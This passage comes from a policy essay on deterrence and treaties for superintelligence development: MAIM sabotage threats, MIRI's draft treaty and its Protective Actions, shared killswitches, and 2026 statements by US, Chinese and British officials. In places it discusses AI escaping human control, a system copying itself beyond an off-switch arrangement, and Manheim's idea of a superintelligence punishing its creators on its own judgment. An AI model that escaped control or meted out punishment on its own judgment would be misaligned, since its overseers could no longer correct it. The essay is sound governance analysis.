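A state that makes the dominance declaration can run its own laboratory without hypocrisy, because it needs one to keep level with its rival. The charge of hypocrisy becomes damaging if sabotage would put that laboratory ahead. Suppose the rival is six months ahead and sabotage would set it back by eighteen months. The threatening state would then lead by a year and be guilty of what it had condemned. To keep its word, it would have to choose sabotage that delayed its rival by about six months, or hold back its own work until the two were level.

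Finally, the developing state might stop all training but keep using its existing model. This satisfies the safety declaration while the pause lasts, provided the model is under control. It does not satisfy the dominance declaration if the model is already good enough to give the state an irresistible lead.

### Threats that use both justifications

MAIM combines the two complaints into a single demand that a state not start an intelligence recursion. A general who worries about Chinese weapons, a scientist who worries about extinction, and an ally of the state building the superintelligence can all support the same red line.

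Hendrycks and Khoja expect inspection and verification to develop over time, but they set no test that a recursion could pass for the developing state to be allowed to begin it. Without one, a government might spend a year improving its safeguards and then learn that its rival also wanted a share of control.

Suppose the developing state expects an 80% chance of sabotage if it ignores the threat, and a 10% chance if it both proves the project safe and shares control. If it makes only one of these concessions, it expects a 60% chance, because the other complaint remains. By Myerson's subtraction, the two concessions together reduce the chance of sabotage by 70 percentage points, but either one alone reduces it by only 20. Few governments could make both at once, since one requires months of testing and the other requires an agreement with a rival. The developing state would therefore have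 to begin with a difficult concession that did little to reduce its risk.

The threatening state could improve this by threatening a different penalty for each complaint. For example, it could reserve sabotage for an unsafe recursion and answer an excessive lead with trade restrictions. A proof of safety would then cut the chance of sabotage from 80% to 10%, even if the rival shared nothing. But the threatening state could no longer use sabotage against a safe bid for dominance. If it is unwilling to accept that, its real demand is a share of control, and it should say so at the start.

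Wide support for a combined threat may not last either. Governments that joined because of the hazard would have no reason to stay once neutral scientists had approved the project. The threatening state could lose much of its coalition just as it turned to dominance, and the developing state would know this.

### Inspections and joint off-switches

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that threats of sabotage will develop into "mutual visibility and leverage", where each state can see into the other's project and stop it. For visibility, they mention chip location checks and AI-assisted inspections of data centres.

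Inspectors would need to look for different things depending on what the threatening state fears. If it fears domination, they should find out who commands the project, what the project does for the army and how far ahead it is. If it fears loss of control, they should find out whether people examine each generation of models before it builds the next, and whether the system can reach the internet. An agreement that covered only safeguards against loss of control would not address a state's fear of conquest.

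A shared off-switch could provide the leverage. Scher and colleagues mention three versions as possible additions to their treaty. American and Chinese officials could install killswitches in each other's chip clusters, so that either government could permanently shut down the other's clusters. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their permission. Or states could place important data centres in third countries, and the host countries could confiscate or destroy a state's centres if it left the treaty.

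A killswitch that both governments have accepted is a much milder threat than a missile, and nobody has to die when it is used. In a crisis, however, each government would be tempted to use it first, because it could disable its rival's computers and keep its own. A linked switch that shut down both countries' clusters would remove most of that temptation. It would also suit the hazard argument better, since a government that sincerely feared for everyone's survival should be willing to lose its own computers too. No version would help once an uncontrolled system had copied itself to machines outside the arrangement.

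### The enforcement clauses in MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's draft treaty rests on the hazard argument, and its limits apply equally to the United States and China. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty forbids any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek is thought to have used for R1. It also requires monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limits low because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before it becomes dangerous. The limits will restrict much harmless work, but a state can check compliance without working out who is ahead.

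Article XII lets members take "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes, when there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, they must first try other means, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As soon as security permits, the attacker must publish a statement of the activities it is targeting and the conditions under which it will stop. It must end the action if the coalition certifies that the activities have ceased, if the target verifiably surrenders or destroys the chips concerned, or if the attacker decides the threat has passed. Members agree not to regard a proper Protective Action as aggression and not to retaliate.

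This is a far clearer assurance than anything in MAIM, but it depends on who issues the certificate. The treaty's Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China, and it decides by consensus. Either can also veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. If the United States attacked a Chinese data centre, it could apparently withhold the certificate that would oblige it to stop, and block a finding that the attack had been unnecessary. China could still end the attack by surrendering its chips, but that would mean giving up far more than the forbidden work. Surprise inspections also need consensus, so a Council member could refuse an inspection of its own site. Barring the parties to a dispute from voting would not help while the Council had only two members, because nobody would be left to vote.

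Article XII also covers states that never joined. A member leaving must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it can still face Protective Actions afterwards. These rules follow from the hazard argument, but an outsider might see two AI powers agreeing to keep everyone else down, and direct the complaint about dominance at the Council itself. Article XII adds to the confusion by invoking the right of self-defence, which fits the aggression argument better.

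The conditions for lifting the treaty's limits could also mix the two justifications. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems and broadly agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Besides these safety conditions, they say leaders may want progress on unemployment, the concentration of power and geopolitical instability. These concerns are reasonable, but a state that stopped because of a shared hazard might have to wait for a solution to great-power rivalry before resuming development.

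### A penalty from the superintelligence itself

In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) proposes a penalty beyond the loss of the project that no state would have to carry out. Governments and companies would publicly agree that anyone who breaks an agreement on superintelligence should lose more than they gained. A future superintelligence that shared ordinary human values would learn of this public agreement, perhaps from its training data, and would either refuse to reward its treacherous creators or punish them.

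The earlier developer's project was worth 20 at a 20% chance of losing control. Suppose that a superintelligence that honoured the agreement would replace the developer's gain of 50 with a loss of 25. The developer would then do better to stop if it believed that its system, if it stayed under control, had more than a one-in-three chance of honouring the agreement. At a 10% chance, the project would still be worth 14, so the developer would continue.

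Whether a developer would believe in such a penalty depends on what it is trying to build. A state seeking dominance wants a system that obeys it and ignores everyone else's agreements. Manheim answers that such a system would be disastrous for its creators too, because it would be explicitly untrustworthy. This is the weakest step in the argument. A government might think a system loyal only to its orders was the most trustworthy kind, and MIRI would doubt that anyone could reliably build either kind with present methods. Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives at least marginally.

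The complaint behind this penalty is a broken promise, rather than aggression or recklessness, so it applies only after states have agreed on rules. One advantage is that no rival can use it as a pretext for an attack. But no government could assure developers who repent that a future superintelligence would forgive them.

### Promising not to attack

Mazarr would replace the threat with a formal pledge by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects, which Washington would adopt as official doctrine. He accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for a pledge to be enough, so he would add better intelligence on rivals' projects, continued investment so that neither country falls far behind, and protection for data centres and essential services. He also wants the United States to use new AI capabilities with restraint, so that others do not conclude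 that it means to subjugate them.

Under such a pledge, a hardened data centre need not look like preparation for conquest, because each side has told the other to expect one.

He addresses the fear of domination by keeping the two countries close in capability and able to retaliate, but he offers less protection against loss of control. He thinks the dangers of advanced AI will mostly arrive one at a time, and that destroying a rival's data centres would not remove them. If one state began an unsafe recursion, the other would have promised not to interfere, and its commitment to keep up might lead it to do the same. The two governments could write an exception for recursion into the pledge, but they would then have to agree on how to recognise recursion, which is the problem the pledge was meant to avoid.

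Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy goes further in the same direction. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. They say explicitly that the strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it. Any threat that remains under such a strategy is an ordinary deterrent, because it would be carried out only in response to an attack. The threatening state no longer has to prove the purpose of its rival's project, and the rival can comply by not attacking anybody.

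The strategy depends on defences keeping pace with new weapons, and Scher and colleagues doubt that they will. They argue, for example, that people may eventually secure all critical software, but that AI systems able to attack it will probably arrive first. They also expect at least one new technology to be too dangerous to defend against. If they are right, a country could survive a rival's victory but not an escaped superintelligence. Frelinger and Mueller's approach therefore answers the fear of domination better than the fear of extinction.

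### Signs of misuse

The easiest way to abuse a safety justification is to use it to protect a lead. If a halt on new training lets everyone keep their existing models, the leader keeps the best ones. One sign of this motive is a proposed limit that falls just above the leader's own systems and just below what its rival plans to build. Another is a refusal to say what evidence of safety would be enough. A sincere government should expect to give something up. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their treaty, and a government using safety as a cover would be unlikely to accept that loss.

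How a saboteur attacks a project can also reveal its motive. If it copies a model's weights before deleting them, it now has the system it said was too dangerous to exist. MIRI's draft forbids using Protective Actions as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime or extracting resources. It does not mention getting ahead in AI, which is the more likely temptation, though the draft's limits on everyone's training would leave less to gain from doing so.

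A government may also apply one rule to itself and another to its rival. It may describe its own lead as stability and its rival's as aggression, or exempt its own and its allies' military laboratories from a safety rule. A practical test is to swap the two countries' names in the declaration and ask whether the government would accept the result as a fair demand. With the names swapped, the specimen safety declaration would require the threatening state to open its laboratories and pause for review, and a government that would find this outrageous should not issue the declaration.

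If the trigger for a threat changes after the target has met the demand, the change is harder to judge, because there can be good reasons for it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit could in three years produce a model that would take 27 times as much computing today. Their treaty therefore lets its technical body revise the limits, subject to the Council's veto, and lets the head of that body make emergency changes for up to thirty days. Such a change is legitimate if it follows a procedure the target has accepted, applies to every member and rests on evidence about the technology. It is suspect if only the target has to do more, or if the new limit appears a week after the target met the old one.

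The most revealing change is a switch from one complaint to the other. Suppose a government demands proof that a rival's system is safe, receives it after a year, and then announces that a system so reliable is too powerful for one country to own. The government may be right about the danger, but its rival has spent that year meeting a demand that didn't resolve the dispute, and will have little reason to believe the next one.

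## Reading what governments and their advisers have said

Real statements are seldom as complete as the two sample declarations. A minister may describe a danger without saying who should act on it, and an adviser may describe a penalty that no government has adopted. To tell whether a statement is a threat, a reader must look for a trigger, a demand and a penalty, and check whether the speaker is in a position to carry out the penalty.

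### Jacob Stokes's advice to Washington

In September 2026, news sites in several countries reported that Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, wanted the United States to bomb Chinese data centres. Stokes is now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, which published his report, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), on 27 August. He supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks how it would affect the rivalry between the United States and China.

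The executive summary ends with nine recommendations for American policymakers, none of which mentions bombing. Stokes asks them to hold an exercise exploring the circumstances in which Washington might step in against a Chinese AGI effort, and the means it might use. He also wants diplomatic channels with Beijing, better tracking of AI progress, and preparations to "reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first".

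In the tabletop scenario exercises that Predd and colleagues ran at RAND, participants received news of an acute crisis and worked out what it meant, while a simulated national security adviser led the discussion. Such an exercise could convince officials that an attack would be foolish.

The headlines had some basis. In the body of the report, Stokes considers what a "laggard state" might do about a rival that was ahead. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as writing that it could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems", and that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". Stokes includes strikes before China has AGI among the options, but warns that bombing would cross a threshold the two countries have never crossed. A French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est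 temps d'envisager*, quotes him calling it the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. At an online event a week after publication, he said that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such action. Stokes therefore wants Washington to study intervention, including possible strikes, but does not advise it to strike.

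Stokes appeals to competition between great powers, not to aggression or shared hazard. He doubts the first premise of the aggression argument, since he thinks that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". His report treats loss of control as one of five ways in which AGI could shift the balance of power. He defends stealing China's technology on legal and moral grounds, because China has allegedly stolen so much of America's. This argument from reciprocity can't justify bombing, because China has not bombed any American data centres. If Washington does hold the exercise, it could usefully have the players draft the letter to the UN Security Council that would have to follow an attack.

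The term "laggard state" is also awkward for an American planner, because the United States currently leads in AI and China is the laggard. Stokes's reasoning would therefore permit Beijing to do now whatever it would permit Washington to do after a surprise Chinese breakthrough.

His report is not a threat, since he addresses it to American officials, asks nothing of China, and could not promise China anything if he did. But Chinese planners will read it, and in terms of Myerson's subtraction, public talk of strikes with no demand attached serves the United States poorly. It raises China's estimate of the chance of attack whatever China does, which makes China more afraid but gives it no more reason to hold back.

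### An adviser taken for a government

The claim became stronger as others repeated it. Wilkins's headline, that it was time to "consider" strikes, was fairly close to what Stokes had written. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, reported a proposal to strike and attributed it to the whole think tank, although CNAS (2025) states in its reports that it takes no institutional positions. A week later, the headline of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, phrased it as an instruction. The German headline of WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) called it a mad proposal that the United States should bomb the centres.

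Some Chinese-language coverage extended its criticism from the think tank to the United States. A video report from a Shanghai outlet, 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), said that Stokes had exposed America's "black hand". *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), from the overseas Chinese site 华侨网, acknowledged that a think-tank report is not a decision of the American government, but then condemned American politicians and think-tank staff for threatening China with military strikes and espionage. It also quoted an American arms analyst, William Hartung, who thought it extremely reckless to strike data centres over how somebody might use them in future. This is the usual objection to preventive force, and it applies no matter who proposes the strikes.

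An adviser can't make a deterrent threat, because an adviser can neither order the penalty nor promise to withhold it. Advisers also contradict one another. Frelinger and Mueller had advised the same government four months earlier to get through the arrival of AGI by becoming more resilient, and a reader who treats Stokes as speaking for Washington has no good reason to leave them out. In July, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argued against any limits in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, starting from AI's potential to amplify a state's power.

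Chinese readers had some excuse for treating outsiders' proposals as a sign of US policy. People move between think tanks and government in Washington, and governments sometimes let outsiders float an idea before adopting it. Better evidence that a government has adopted an idea would be an order, a budget line, a published doctrine, or a serving official repeating the idea in public.

### Washington's wish to win

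The US government describes its goal in AI as winning. In January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In the autumn of 2026 he was still arguing for winning the race, which he by then described as a race to "super intelligence".

The 2025 order directed American officials to revise or rescind rules that stood in the way of the policy. It contains no accusation or threat against a rival. Still, if Beijing wanted to accuse Washington of seeking dominance, it would probably begin by quoting the order. A signed order is harder to dismiss as boasting than a campaign speech. But the stated purposes of dominance are human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, and the conduct the order requires is deregulation. The order is therefore ambiguous evidence of a declared aim and no evidence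 of hostile conduct.

American complaints about Chinese AI have had another basis. In September 2026 American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "aggressive, malicious and targeted distillation activities", according to a Reuters report quoted in Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so the complaint was about copying and did not make the aggression argument, despite the word "aggressive". A company that learns from a rival's model is catching up and does not yet have an irresistible lead. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, answered that the two countries should strengthen cooperation.

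A reported American plan from August looks more like coercion. Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026) describes a letter that Washington meant to send to countries in its AI Opportunity Partnership, telling them that they could not also belong to duplicative initiatives. This demand presumably carries a penalty, since a country that refused might lose its place in the partnership. But the demand is addressed to America's partners and concerns their memberships. China's foreign ministry replied by asking all parties to drop the "zero-sum mentality".

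The US and Chinese governments have also been talking about AI. Stokes notes that the two leaders discussed it when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. A memo described in IAPS's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* refers to an agreement between the two governments on a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. IAPS, which also published Delaney's essay, suggests a standard written template so that officials can start using it quickly.

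### Warnings from Beijing

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, published an article on the dangers of AI in the journal of the country's internet regulator. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that Chen listed six risks, beginning with the danger to "our political security, institutional security, and ideological security". He meant that hostile people could use AI to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. He also named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

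Chen bases his case on protecting the Chinese state from people with powerful tools. He does not accuse the United States of seeking a decisive strategic advantage. In his article, he describes the two models as hacking tools and does not suggest that they might escape from their makers. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wants a comprehensive domestic system for preventing and controlling AI risks, which the Chinese authorities would have to build.

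Chen was warning of harms he expected, not threatening to cause them, although a spy chief who names a rival's products can easily sound threatening. The harms in his article would come from hackers and rumour-mongers, and he does not say that China will act in response to anything Anthropic or OpenAI might do next.

Officials sometimes phrase a threat as a warning. According to China's account of a 2022 call, Xi Jinping told President Biden, while discussing Taiwan, that those who play with fire will perish by it. The wording resembles a safety warning, but Xi was addressing a particular government about particular conduct, and China would plainly be the one to cause the harm. Readers can test any statement on AI in the same way, by asking whether it names something the other side should stop doing and who would bring about the bad result.

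Another kind of Chinese statement is closer to the hazard argument. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the theory journal in which the Communist Party sets out its thinking, published an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally. It warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could even threaten human survival. These warnings are nearly the same as the first two premises of the hazard argument.

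Still, the essay does not demand that the United States halt, or promise that China will. Someone can believe that a technology endangers everyone and conclude that their own country should develop it more carefully, or sooner. Chinese policy in the autumn of 2026 was consistent with that. Rao (2026) describes the combination in a headline, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) sets Chen's fears beside the "AI Plus" programme, which is meant to spread AI through the economy, government, research and daily life.

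China's foreign ministry has come nearer to making a demand. In November, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026), its spokesperson Mao Ning called the cyber risks of AI "a common challenge facing all countries" and said that states should write new rules under the United Nations. Her request applied to every government, including China's, and she mentioned no penalty for refusing. Mao was responding to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had reportedly judged that China was "highly likely" to use AI frequently for hacking by 2028. She described the British claim as a new way of suppressing China's AI development. If a forecast can draw that response, a demand to stop development for safety's sake will need a good deal of evidence behind it.

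### Burnham's line in the sand

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

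Burnham argues from shared hazard and appeals to all states, beginning with Britain and the rest of the G20. The Compact is a proposed agreement, and it makes no threat because none of its four subjects is a penalty. The prime minister's office nevertheless headed the announcement "We need to draw a line in the sand", a phrase that usually comes before a threat.

Such an agreement could still affect later threats. Limits that a state has accepted matter under both Walzer's test and the *Nicaragua* judgment, so a government that signed the Compact and then ran an unsupervised recursion would be easier to accuse. The signatories would first have to turn "humans must keep control" into a rule specific enough for outsiders to recognise a breach. Disclosure of incidents might be more useful in the short run, because it would give neutral countries evidence to examine when one great power called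 another's project dangerous.

### Whether a government has made the charge or the threat

None of these American, Chinese or British statements calls a rival's superintelligence project aggression or threatens to sabotage one. A government may still have done either, because governments make some threats privately and a state preparing covert sabotage would be unlikely to announce it.

China has accused the United States of preparing sabotage, but of infrastructure rather than AI projects. On 27 August 2026, the foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian accused Washington of "cyber pre-positioning for large-scale sabotage in the future" (Global Times, *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head*, 2026). Lin was answering a question about hacking, and his example was an alleged American intrusion into the centre that keeps China's official time. A reader who searched for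 "sabotage" and "China" could easily mistake this for a dispute over AI projects.

Iran gave a more ordinary reason even when it attacked an Amazon data centre in Bahrain. Its state media said the site supported American military and intelligence operations, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*.

This is awkward for supporters of MAIM, who present it as a description of how AI powers already relate to one another. A government may well fear sabotage that nobody has threatened, and that fear may make it more cautious. But for a threat to work, the government must also know what is demanded of it and have some assurance that complying will be rewarded. If the stand-off exists in 2026, it lacks both the demand and the assurance.

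### Sears's theory and the Baruch Plan

Most of these statements treat AI as a matter of national security, including some that describe dangers to everyone. The political scientist Nathan Sears offered an explanation in his doctoral dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023). He drew on the idea of securitisation, developed by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other scholars. On this view, an issue becomes a security issue when leaders persuade an audience that it threatens the survival of something precious, usually the nation, and so justifies extraordinary measures. Sears was interested in the rarer cases in which the threat is to humanity, and in why great powers so often fail to act on them.

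His answer is rivalry. Leaders can describe a new danger as a threat to all people, which governments should restrain together, or as a threat to the nation, chiefly because a rival might master it before they do, in which case their government should try to master it first. Great powers that distrust each other usually act on the second view, since a state that restrained itself alone would be at its rival's mercy. They may still express the first view in public.

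In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose between "the quick and the dead". His proposal, known as the Baruch Plan, was for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity and inspect the rest, with punishments that no great power could veto. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock once the system was working.

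Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy existing weapons within three months, and they would keep the veto. Both men said that the bomb endangered the world, but they disagreed about which side should be weaker while the plan was carried out. Baruch's sequence would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb in secret. The Commission endorsed the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

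How well this supports Sears depends on whether either side meant its offer. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and the United States tested atomic weapons at Bikini Atoll while the talks were going on. The theory describes rivalry overriding a genuine concern for humanity, which is what happened if both governments were sincere. If neither was, their talk of humanity was mostly for show, and we can learn less from the episode about why such concern fails.

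Several of the statements about AI fit the theory well. Stokes treats loss of control, a danger to everyone, as one factor in the balance of power between two countries. Chen puts the safety of China's political system first. Trump's order sets dominance as the aim, and Dodge and Hochberg oppose arms control because AI makes states powerful. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes the superpower competition as "barely controlled" and sees little sign of an arms control agreement. Even the notification mechanism, the most cooperative item on the list, covers incidents that could affect national security.

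The *Qiushi* essay and Burnham's proposal fit Sears's theory less well, because both put humanity first, but they are weak evidence against it. The theory concerns what great powers do, and a government gives up very little by publishing an essay. Britain is not one of the two leading AI powers, so it would give up less than they would by accepting limits.

If we dismissed every cooperative statement as easy to make and counted every competitive one as proof, no statement could count against Sears's claim. It would count against the claim if Washington or Beijing gave up something that mattered to its position against the other because of the shared danger. For example, the leading state might halt a recursion it believed it could win, admit foreign inspectors to its best laboratory, or give its rival a safety method that would also make the rival's systems more useful. Notifying a rival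 about accidents is a small step in that direction, and would count for more if one government reported an incident that embarrassed it.

Rival governments have accepted such sacrifices before. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, partly because fallout was reaching people everywhere. The agreement limited the weapons at the centre of their rivalry, so it is a better counterexample than the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer, since aerosol propellants gave no country a military advantage. But the three governments went on testing underground, so they removed much of the shared hazard without giving up the competition. Hendrycks and Khoja's idea of ruling out recursion but not other AI work would be a similar bargain.
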